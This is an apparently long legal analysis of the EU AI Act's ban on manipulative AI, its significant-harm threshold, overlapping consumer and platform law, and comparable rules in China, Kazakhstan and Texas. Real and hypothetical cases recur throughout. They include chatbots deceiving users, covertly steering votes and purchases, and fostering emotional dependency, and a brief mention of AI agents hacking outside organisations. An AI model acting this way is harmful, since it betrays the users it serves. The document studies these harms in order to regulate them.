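Both bans carry the Act's top fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. For EU institutions that use a banned system, the maximum is €1.5 million, according to the European Commission.

The main enforcers are the *market surveillance authorities* that each member state chooses. They can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so Marek's sister or a consumer group could complain for him. If the case has effects in other countries, the authority must inform the European Commission and its counterparts there, and the Commission may then decide whether the system is a prohibited practice.

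Some countries divide enforcement of the Article 5 bans between authorities. A Danish law published on Retsinformation, the state's legal database, makes the digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, responsible for the bans on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The data protection authority handles certain other bans, such as the one on predicting crimes by profiling, according to the agency's main guide to Article 5, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

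Companies have had to obey the bans since February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission noted in a report on whether to amend the list of prohibited practices. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Digital Omnibus did not change the manipulation ban but expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The Omnibus also added two bans, which carry the same maximum fine as the manipulation ban, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

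The Commission has also drafted new guidelines, but they cover the classification of high-risk systems and the Act's transparency duties, according to another law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The 2025 Guidelines therefore still seem to be the Commission's main guidance on manipulation.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(a). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test, but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not the manipulation of users. Websites sometimes describe "first cases" under the ban without naming the authority that decided them, and these descriptions are not reliable evidence that the cases exist.

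Denmark has at least begun to inspect companies. In September 2026, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). These inspections may not have been about how telemarketers treat customers, because the agency also enforces the ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions. The Bundesnetzagentur gives call centres that track their staff's anger as an example of this banned practice.

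## Does requiring significant harm leave too much manipulation lawful?

The chatbot that lied to Marek to earn a €15 fee falls outside Article 5(1)(a) only because he lost so little. Critics objected to the harm condition from the start, and some thought it would leave hardly any manipulation banned. Most critics were writing about drafts of the Act, though, and the final text addresses part of their criticism.

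### Steering that does no separate damage

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that the Commission's 2021 proposal seemed to permit manipulative AI as long as it was unlikely to harm an individual. The paper defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly using another person's decision-making for one's own ends by exploiting some vulnerability. Under that definition, a company can manipulate people without leaving them worse off, and the proposal would not have stopped it from doing so.

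In briefings, the Commission illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound played in lorry cabins to push drivers to work longer than is safe. AI would find the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Commission's examples bordered on the fantastical. The lorry example also makes the harm condition look unimportant, because exhausted lorry drivers are obviously dangerous. If an insurance company played the same sound in its offices and the clerks stayed at their desks for another twenty minutes, the ban would probably not apply.

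The EU has since dealt with several of their more specific complaints, at least in part:

| Complaint about the 2021 draft | What changed | Does the complaint survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The ban requires an intention to distort behaviour, which few vendors would admit | The effect of distorting behaviour is now enough | Mostly not, though "purposefully" may still cause disputes |
| Harm can build up without any single serious event | Harm that accumulates over time now counts | Only as a problem of proof |
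| Only harm to individuals counts | Harm to a group of persons now counts too | Partly, because damage to society may not count |
| The draft excludes distortion that arises from how users behave, as with biased ratings on a dating app | The exclusion now covers only outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee | Partly |
| Vendors can sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to make it manipulative | The Guidelines expect providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Partly, because the Guidelines are not binding |
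| Manipulation without harm is lawful | The harm must now be significant, but it may be financial | Yes |

Their main complaint therefore applies to the final Act as well, and the threshold for harm is now higher.

Legal Theory Blog's *Uğuz on Emotional AI Surveillance and the EU AI Act* (2026) summarises a newer argument from autonomy, by Öznur Uğuz, about AI that recognises or infers people's emotions. Uğuz divides autonomy into authenticity (roughly, having desires that are your own) and agency (roughly, being able to act on them). Surveillance with such AI can interfere with people's decisions through coercion or manipulation, and Uğuz argues that the two may need different rules and that the AI Act leaves gaps.

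The harm condition looks like one of these gaps. Transport for London has tested emotional surveillance at some Underground stations, partly to attract advertisers, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*. Suppose a station in Lyon, where EU law applies, used similar cameras to pick out passengers who looked miserable and show them advertisements for ice cream. Even if a regulator proved that this appreciably impaired a passenger's decision, she would lose only about €4, which probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

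Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) comments that one could read the Guidelines as permitting manipulation beyond a person's consciousness if nobody intends harm, such as when a company wants to offer a better service. This goes a little too far, because a company's good intentions don't protect it if significant harm was reasonably likely, and the European Commission notes that a practice outside the AI Act's bans may still break other laws. But the comment is right about Tom, the smoker whose chatbot secretly made him quit, because the ban does not protect him.

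The best reply is that many violations of autonomy are too minor to ban, and the law needs a way to exclude them. Requiring significant harm does that, but crudely, because it measures the seriousness of an intrusion by the damage that follows. It excludes the ice cream case, which seems right, but also Tom's case, and he has a much better complaint. Cohen thinks that even well-meant manipulation is justified only in exceptional cases, because it denies people the chance to consider the manipulator's aims and pursue their own.

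A law could limit which manipulation it bans without requiring significant harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to Canada's privacy law, which lets organisations use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Under a similar rule for manipulation, a court could condemn the hidden cues in Tom's bedtime audio without finding that they hurt him. Companies would find it harder to predict how a court would apply this standard, but they already have to predict which harms it would consider significant.

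*Cognitive Freedom and Legal Accountability* (2025), an article in a Cambridge journal on AI law, proposes legal protection for cognitive freedom, supported by real-time audits. The proposal would address the objection more directly. But if the audits covered private conversations, someone would have to inspect what people tell their chatbots, which would also be an intrusion.

### Harm to an election

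Some manipulation does little harm to each person but a lot to society. For this reason, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a policy paper from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommended adding *societal harm* to the ban. Its examples were damage to the democratic process, the rule of law and equality.

Suppose an AI system identifies 40,000 people who are likely to vote against a new motorway in a close referendum. It falsely tells them that the queues at their polling stations are four hours long, and they stay at home. The motorway's supporters win by 10,000 votes. None of the 40,000 is ill or poorer as a result. Cohen similarly wrote about the 2021 draft that manipulation deprives voters of the authorship of their votes and can undermine trust in elections without causing physical or psychological harm.

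The institute also wanted the EU to drop the word "subliminal" so that the ban would cover any manipulative technique. The final text keeps the word but adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, which achieves much of what the institute wanted. This addition alone may change little, as one of the institute's examples shows. An AI system uses a sensor on someone's water bottle to infer that they are probably thirsty, then shows them a Coca-Cola advertisement. The 2021 draft would not have covered this, because the person can see the advertisement. A regulator might now try to call it manipulative, but a can of cola does not cause significant harm, so the advertisement remains lawful under Article 5(1)(a).

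The institute got less on societal harm. The final article covers harm to a "group of persons", which would include 40,000 voters. But a lost vote doesn't fit any of the main types of harm the Commission lists: physical, psychological, financial and economic. The article itself doesn't limit significant harm to these types, so a court could still count a lost vote.

One reason not to add societal harm is that someone would have to decide what harms society. A regulator with the power to fine companies for damaging democracy might use that power against the government's critics, particularly just before an election. The Future of Life Institute suggested keeping the term narrow by limiting it to democracy, the rule of law and equality, or by borrowing the idea of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It also argued that the burden on business would be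 small. According to a cost analysis it cited, the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and the societal harm condition would affect even fewer.

That answers the worry about cost better than the worry about power. The rest of the article limits the regulator's power, because the regulator would still have to prove that a listed technique was used and that a decision was impaired. It would be fairly safe to let a regulator judge a false message about queues, but much more dangerous to let it judge a true but frightening message about the motorway, whether or not the law mentioned society.

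### Influence that takes months

Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, is concerned with systems that gradually change people's habits through rewards and feedback too slight to notice. Leiser argues that a regulator would struggle to show where influence falls below conscious awareness, and also to show that it caused harm, which medicine, psychology and law define differently.

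The difficulty about consciousness matters less than Leiser suggests. Leiser quotes the leaked final text but sometimes reads the ban as if it still covered only subliminal techniques. A regulator can now rely on a manipulative or deceptive technique instead, even one the person noticed, but the difficulty about causing harm remains.

Leiser would keep the harm condition but have courts read the ban as covering techniques with the *potential* to cause physical or psychological harm. Potential harm would be easier to prove, but this reading would leave out purely financial losses, which the final Act includes. A borrower who lost €20,000 without distress might have less protection under Leiser's reading.

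The problem of proof is most serious in long conversations with chatbots. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow believes he would still be alive without them. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts it would have covered this case. The man was already in despair, so attributing his death to the chatbot alone would be difficult. Proving that it "purposefully" manipulated him would be harder still, since the company wanted to keep its users talking and had nothing to gain from his death.

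The word "purposefully" may be less of an obstacle than Krook thinks, because the European Commission interprets it as not requiring a human to intend the manipulation. Krook also argues that the Act in effect requires harm to be reasonably foreseeable rather than intended, and that companies can now foresee such harm because the earlier cases are public.

Krook suggests testing causation by asking whether the AI *contributed* to the harm. Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow, was mentally ill, and a chatbot had told him that he would succeed. Both facts may help explain what he did. Krook also cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old British girl to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. In his conclusion about how she came to take her own life, the coroner named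 both her depression and "the negative effects of online content". Krook overstates the inquest's legal weight by calling it a precedent, since an inquest does not decide who is legally liable and a British coroner does not bind EU courts. The inquest does show that an official can reach a conclusion about accumulated influence without finding one decisive image or message.

A regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) has an easier task than a court deciding who caused one death. The Guidelines require only a plausible causal link, and the harm need only be reasonably likely. If records from thousands of conversations showed that a chatbot tended to deepen users' existing despair, the regulator would not need to prove what happened to the Belgian man.

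Dropping the harm condition would also help less than one might expect, because the regulator would still have to prove that the technique led people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. When influence is slow, that is at least as hard to prove as harm. A woman whose AI companion has discouraged her from going out for two years may be unable to name a single evening when it changed her mind, but it would be easier to show that she has lost friends. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* finds that the AI Act is poorly suited to harms that develop within a relationship and vulnerabilities that emerge only during it. It recommends developing a dedicated theory of harm, which suggests that a better harm test may be more useful here than none.

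### A different technique for every person

Cohen's complaint about vulnerable groups was part of a broader one, that the categories in the 2021 draft did not fit what machine learning does. A system that adapts to one person's weak points can do the same to millions of people without stopping. It is also harder to expose, because only the recipient sees a message written for one person. By contrast, many shoppers know why a shop charges €9.99 instead of €10, because everyone sees the same price and journalists have written about the trick.

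There is some evidence that tailoring persuasion to the individual works. Leiser describes an experiment in which Kaptein and colleagues first measured which kinds of persuasion each participant was most susceptible to. They then sent text messages to the participants, who were trying to snack less between meals and did not know that the messages contained persuasive content. Messages that matched a participant's profile reduced snacking more than other messages did. The hidden tailoring helped people do what they were already trying to do, so the experiment also shows why a ban on all hidden tailoring would be too broad.

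The final text answers most of Cohen's complaint. Article 5(1)(a) now protects any adult from manipulative techniques, and the European Commission counts tailored messages among them. But the article does not prohibit tailored messages unless there is significant harm.

Tailoring can also make harm harder to recognise. Suppose a shopping and leisure assistant learns to keep each person online using whatever works on them. It gets Ivo to spend €90 on bets, talks Petra out of an evening class and persuades Luis to miss his brother's birthday. The losses have little in common, and a regulator who looked at any one complaint would find no significant harm.

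The regulator can reply by considering the harm a system does across all its users. An assistant that exploits any weakness it finds will eventually exploit a gambling addict. If it has a million users and seriously harms one in ten thousand, it does significant harm to a hundred people, even if everyone else loses very little. So a system that searches for weaknesses may be more likely to meet the significant-harm condition than one that only sells expensive tea.

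### Why keep the condition?

The European Commission argues for reading the bans narrowly because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the highest fines. This argument is about how to interpret Article 5, but it also supports having a harm condition. A ban removes a practice from the market, which is a drastic response to a €15 fee. Boine (2025), in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, thinks the ban covers too little, so she recommends interpreting the Act's key terms more broadly.

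The point about fines is perhaps the weaker half of the Commission's argument. The Act sets only a maximum, so a regulator could impose a small fine for a small wrong. But a company deciding whether to launch a product will still think about the maximum, especially while nobody knows how authorities will apply the ban.

The effect on ordinary advertising is a better reason to keep the harm condition. Much advertising might count as subliminal under a literal reading of the Commission's description, but the condition means that regulators seldom have to decide whether it does. Without the condition, the legality of many advertisements would depend on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which philosophers have not agreed on.

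Consumer law already bans commercial practices that materially distort people's buying decisions, with no separate requirement of significant harm, and there is still plenty of advertising. Lawmakers can therefore protect advertisers in other ways, but this doesn't show that they could simply delete the harm condition from Article 5(1)(a), whose terms are newer and vaguer.

Defenders of the condition can also say that other laws cover manipulation that does less harm. This is probably true of Marek's €15, since consumer law exists to stop tricks like false deadlines. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU media law also bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. Cohen points out that this ban is strict, so it would cover a hidden image that did no harm.

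### When nobody is buying anything

The argument from other laws is less convincing for adults who are not making a consumer decision. Suppose Nadia is undecided about a referendum on closing a nuclear power station. She discusses it for several weeks with a free chatbot whose maker wants the plant closed. The chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that she worries about her son's health. Whenever she leans towards keeping the plant open, it brings up childhood cancer and leaves out the studies that might reassure her. Nadia votes for closure, and her health and finances are unaffected.

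A regulator could make a good case that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and impaired Nadia's decision, but would have trouble finding significant harm. Consumer law protects economic decisions, so it would not normally cover a vote, though it might apply if the same technique also kept her paying for a service. Leiser points out that the Digital Services Act's rule against manipulative design applies only to online platforms and their interfaces, and it may not cover what a chatbot writes. Data protection law could apply to the use of what Nadia had said about her son, but the authority would then decide whether the company was entitled to use that information, which is not quite her complaint. Even data protection law might not apply if the chatbot had played on a fear that most parents share, without using anything it knew about her.

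Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the manipulation bans in the 2021 draft of the AI Act added little to consumer law except protection for non-economic decisions, and that the harm condition limited the value of that addition. Their criticism still applies, and it seems to be the best argument for changing the condition. Requiring significant harm does limited damage where consumer law covers the smaller cases. The requirement is harder to defend for votes and other non-economic decisions, where the Act could have added most.

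The harm requirement can produce odder results when the decision is personal. Krook recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and encouraged him to divorce his wife. Suppose a chatbot persuaded a woman to leave her husband by deceiving her about its feelings, and a year later she was content and he was severely depressed. Article 5(1)(a) might apply, because the significant harm can be to someone other than the person manipulated. But it would apply because of his depression, even though the chatbot had manipulated her.

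## Which EU rules protect free choice without requiring proof of significant harm?

False deadlines like the one that cost Marek €15 have been illegal throughout the EU since 2007. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. A consumer authority could act against the payday lender without showing that Marek lost anything.

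The directive applies to businesses that deal with consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms, and in autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two more laws that concern manipulation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What the authority has to show | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general clause | In force | Businesses dealing with consumers | A careless or dishonest practice is likely to distort the average consumer's decision about a product | Will test |
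| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Online platforms | The interface deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free and informed decisions | Will test |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposal | Businesses with an online interface for consumers | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort economic behaviour | Will test |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13 | Proposal | Businesses that personalise prices | The pricing is reasonably likely to harm someone they know to be a minor or vulnerable | Harm test |
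| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Providers of AI companions and chatbots that minors can use | The design is likely to create emotional dependencies | Closer to a harm test |

### How consumer law tests a decision

Outside the blacklist, a practice is unfair under the directive's general clause if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of *professional diligence*, roughly the care and honesty that consumers can reasonably expect from a business. It must also materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. As in Article 5(1)(a), that means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Under the directive, this must be a *transactional decision*. National authorities must be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

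A transactional decision is a decision about whether, and on what terms, to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or whether to use a contractual right. A decision to do nothing also counts. The Court of Justice of the EU reads the term broadly, and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes the decision to enter a shop.

So Ana made a transactional decision when her AI companion talked her out of cancelling. If it falsely hinted that she would lose her old messages, the company has probably broken the directive's rule against misleading consumers, even if the subscription costs very little.

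The directive is less clear about a truthful plea that the companion saved for an hour when Ana is usually lonely. The closest rule is the ban on *aggressive practices*, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A company with a record of Ana's moods arguably has that sort of power. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, using information about people's vulnerabilities could amount to undue influence, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

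An authority does not have to find a customer whom the practice actually misled. *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) arose from a Danish prosecution of a television company whose advertisements displayed a monthly charge much more prominently than a second, six-monthly charge. The Court of Justice held that splitting a price like this is misleading if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression of a good price and to cause a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A national court therefore judges the actual advertisement by its probable effect on a hypothetical viewer.

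This makes the will test far easier to apply than when judges had to work out what was going on in a suspect's mind. It also means that much of the argument is now about the average consumer, which is a legal standard, not a statistical average. Judges may use their own view of how a typical person would react.

### Can the average consumer be biased?

EU law describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This seems close to the rational chooser that Boine criticizes EU law for assuming, and an Italian court raised much the same concern in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22).

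Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers personal loans together with insurance policies that had nothing to do with the loans. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice. Part of the concern was *framing*, meaning that the way someone presents a choice affects what people choose. A customer who sees both contracts together may assume that the loan depends on buying the insurance. The Italian court asked whether to replace the classical picture of the average consumer with one based on research into people's limited rationality.

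In November 2024, the Court of Justice kept the existing definition but held that it does not rule out that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair a person's decision. It also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance at the same time is not always aggressive, or even unfair.

After the judgment, a company can no longer argue that bias is irrelevant because the law assumes careful shoppers. But an authority has to show that the particular practice was likely to change what a reasonably careful person would do. Pointing to a bias isn't enough, since almost any shop display frames a choice somehow. Boine's objection therefore still applies, though with less force, because people who are less careful than the standard still have to rely on the directive's narrower protection for vulnerable groups.

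### Chatbots that get things wrong

In 2026, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed chatbot cases concerning DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI after the companies offered commitments. The cases were about inaccurate output, not manipulation. In DeepSeek's case, the authority was concerned that the company had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up.

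When an authority accepts commitments, it does not decide whether the company broke the law, so these cases are weak precedents. But they suggest that the authority thinks consumer law can apply to a chatbot people use for free. That presumably means treating the choice to use the chatbot as a transactional decision.

If that is right, consumer law may help Tom, whose insomnia chatbot secretly put him off cigarettes. The directive probably doesn't protect his decision to stop smoking, because the company wasn't selling cigarettes. But he also decided each night to keep using the chatbot, and the company left out a fact that would very likely have changed his mind. An authority could call this a misleading omission without finding that it harmed him.

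Nadia might make a similar argument about the chatbot that steered her towards closing the nuclear power station. If she had known that its maker wanted the plant closed, she might have used a different one. But the directive applies only if the maker is acting as a business, so a campaign group that gives away a chatbot to win a referendum may fall outside it. Even if Nadia succeeded, the authority would be protecting her choice of chatbot rather than her vote.

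### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 is the rule in force closest to the Commission's talk of free will. It bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". These decisions need not involve money. The article targets *dark patterns*, interface designs that mislead or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include repeatedly asking for permission after the user has refused and making an account much harder to close than to open.

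In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for deceptive design. X was selling blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. Article 25 of the Act did not require the Commission to prove that an impostor had cheated anyone.

The article's second paragraph makes the first much narrower. It excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If a marketplace hides the button for declining a paid membership, consumer law applies instead, because that is a commercial practice. If a social network makes it hard to refuse tracking, the GDPR applies, and it requires consent to be freely given. Article 25 still covers choices that fall outside both laws, such as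 whether to report an illegal post when the platform has put the reporting form five menus deep.

How much Article 25 still prohibits depends on what "covered" means. If it means every practice that the other laws regulate, a trick assessed and allowed under consumer law could also fall outside Article 25. If it means only the practices they forbid, Article 25 would prohibit more, but companies could face two different standards for the same button. The first reading, which excludes more, seems more natural.

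Article 25 also does little about AI companions, because it covers online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a companion isn't spread to the public.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and carry its substance over into a regulation, which would apply directly in all member states instead of requiring each to pass its own law. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply a year after the law entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

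Before the Commission published its text, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) called for an ambitious law in *Digital Fairness Act*. They argued that manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine people's autonomy and well-being, and that business models built on keeping users engaged predictably lead to such designs. In the public consultation, which ended in October 2025, consumer organisations asked for stricter rules and platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for new ones, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*.

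Article 10 of the proposal draws on Article 25 but applies to any business with an online interface for consumers. It would forbid designing or operating the interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. It would come with a list of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could add to without a new law.

Article 10 has a wider reach than Article 25, but it refers to economic behaviour, while Article 25 protects free and informed decisions of any kind. The word "otherwise" in Article 10 suggests that the drafters saw deception and manipulation as ways of distorting economic behaviour, and the whole proposal concerns commercial practices. The words about deceiving and manipulating could be read on their own, and might then cover a chatbot that steers a vote, but Nadia should probably not rely on that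 reading.

Tom might gain more, because his complaint depends on whether continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft makes it clear that it does.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive refers to mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can result from what happens to a person as well as from the category they belong to. A man whose wife has just died might qualify under the proposal, though the Commission doesn't treat loneliness alone as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b)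 of the AI Act.

For people in debt, the new wording could be narrower than Article 5(1)(b), because under the draft a misfortune counts only if it impairs judgement. The definition might leave out someone who is struggling with four loans but understands all of them.

Article 13 of the draft bans personalised pricing based on profiling if the pricing is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Harm is a sensible condition here, because a personalised price may be a discount. If profiling shows that a visitor to a museum's website is sixteen and the museum charges her half price, the pricing doesn't harm her. Unlike the AI Act, the article doesn't require the harm to be significant.

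Article 12, on personalised advertising, bans advertising based on profiling when the business knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as health information. The ban depends on neither test. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban that included advertising which exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves this out. Article 12 might therefore not cover an advertiser that guesses from someone's ordinary browsing that she is lonely. An authority would have to rely on the general clause and show that the advertisement was likely to distort her decision.

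If the draft passes unchanged, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU, even if the company manipulated purchases without causing significant harm. The maximum under the AI Act is only slightly higher, at 7%. This weakens one argument for the harm condition in Article 5(1)(a), which is that such large fines need a high threshold.

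### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote about them for the European Parliament's research service in May. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would create one for minors. It would also restrict children under fifteen from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms.

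Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

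Article 14 does not clearly fit either test. It resembles a harm test because a dependency is a result, like an injury, and the provider must predict whether its design will produce one. But part of what a dependent child loses is the ability to do without the chatbot, which is a loss of autonomy. Most will tests fail when influence is slow because they require someone to identify a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Article 14 does not require this, nor does it require proof of depression, falling marks or any other resulting damage.

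On balance, it is closer to a harm test, with a low threshold and a type of harm that the AI Act's guidelines don't single out. Dependency also seems to describe what is wrong with some AI companions better than a distorted decision or a financial loss does.

Roeingh gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to depend on the companion instead of on other people. It is hard to tell when this has happened. A teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot after a bad day is attached to it, perhaps harmlessly. If the chatbot acts upset whenever she leaves, or discourages her from seeing friends, the case for calling it dependency is much stronger. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

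Article 14 doesn't ban companionship or emotional engagement, though officials have again described the text as stricter than it is. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

One part of the article avoids having to define dependency. It would bar chatbots by default from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. An inspector can check this by telling a chatbot something in one conversation and seeing whether it comes up in the next. The rule is cruder than a ban on dependency because it also restricts memory that makes a chatbot better at helping with homework. The safety exception matters because a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts could be dangerous.

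The KIDS Act may overlap with other laws. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) notes that under the Digital Services Act, platforms accessible to minors must already protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Writing before the Digital Fairness Act appeared, she also expected it to cover many of the same designs.

Article 14 would not help the woman whose companion spent two years discouraging her from going out, because she is an adult. If she pays for the companion, her best argument under EU consumer law may be that it distorted her decision to keep subscribing. An authority would need to show that such a companion is likely to keep the average user subscribing when they would otherwise have left, but it would not need to prove that losing her friends was a significant harm. The company could reply that its customers stay because they like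 the companion.

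## How have lawmakers outside the EU defined manipulation by AI?

An adult whose AI companion discourages her from seeing her friends would have a more direct complaint in China than in the EU. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 forbid companion services from fostering emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and they protect adults as well as children. Texas's manipulation clause would not help her, because it covers only AI that someone intends to use to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. In Kazakhstan, her case might depend on how a court interprets the word "or" in the law.

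### Kazakhstan may not require harm

Kazakhstan's AI law dates from November 2025. It came into force on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes the law as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

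Article 17 of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the unofficial English translation, prohibits AI systems that use "subconscious, manipulative or other methods" to distort a person's behaviour. The methods must also "limit the ability to make informed decisions or force" people into decisions that could harm someone or threaten to. If the words about harm describe only the forced decisions, a system that limits informed choice is illegal even if nobody is likely to be hurt. If they apply to the whole clause, Kazakhstan has a harm test like the EU's, but with a much lower threshold.

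The official Russian text, also published by the Republic of Kazakhstan, supports the view that impaired choice is enough. The words about harm come straight after the second mention of "decisions", which refers to forced decisions, and most naturally describe only those. If they also described the informed decisions, the rule would strangely protect people's ability to make informed decisions that may cause harm. A court could instead read the words as describing the methods, since the Russian pronoun is plural, but the word for "methods" is fourteen words further back, so this reading is less natural.

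Similarly, Article 9 of Kazakhstan's law requires those who operate AI systems to preserve people's "autonomy and free will in decision-making". This article is binding, whereas EU officials used the phrase "free will" in press releases.

On this reading, Article 17 would probably cover the payday lender whose false deadline cost Marek €15, and the chatbot that secretly made Tom quit smoking. It might also cover the chatbot that played on Nadia's fears before the referendum. An authority would not have to show that the impairment was appreciable or that the person would otherwise have decided differently.

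Because this broad clause covers "other methods", it might apply to an AI translator that garbles a loan contract, even though nobody is manipulating the borrower. The article also prohibits systems that *possess* the forbidden capability, and almost any fluent chatbot could manipulate people if someone instructed it to. Officials presumably won't ban them all, so they will have to decide how much a system's design and actual use matter.

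Kazakhstan's law may protect vulnerable people less than others. Its next prohibition covers exploiting someone's moral or physical vulnerability due to age, disability, social status or any other circumstance, but only if the purpose is to cause harm or create a threat of it. A company that exploits lonely people usually wants their money and doesn't care whether they suffer, so the prohibition may not apply. An authority might do better to rely on the general clause, even when the person is vulnerable. The EU took the opposite approach in Article 5(1)(b), which makes a case involving vulnerable people easier to prove.

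Owners who discover a risk of prohibited manipulation must act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary. But the AI law leaves penalties to other laws, so its broad wording alone doesn't show how severe enforcement will be.

### Texas copied the EU's test and then dropped it

Republican state representative Capriglione introduced the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in December 2024. A section of the bill headed "Manipulation of human behavior to circumvent informed decision-making" reproduced Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act almost word for word, including both its will test and its harm test. One small difference was that the bill required harm to be "likely", as the European Parliament's 2023 text did, rather than "reasonably likely".

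Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor abandoned it after fellow Republicans called its language too restrictive. They reportedly objected to rules modelled on a Colorado law about discrimination by high-risk AI systems. The manipulation section may therefore have been dropped along with the rest of the bill, without anyone deciding that a will test was a bad idea.

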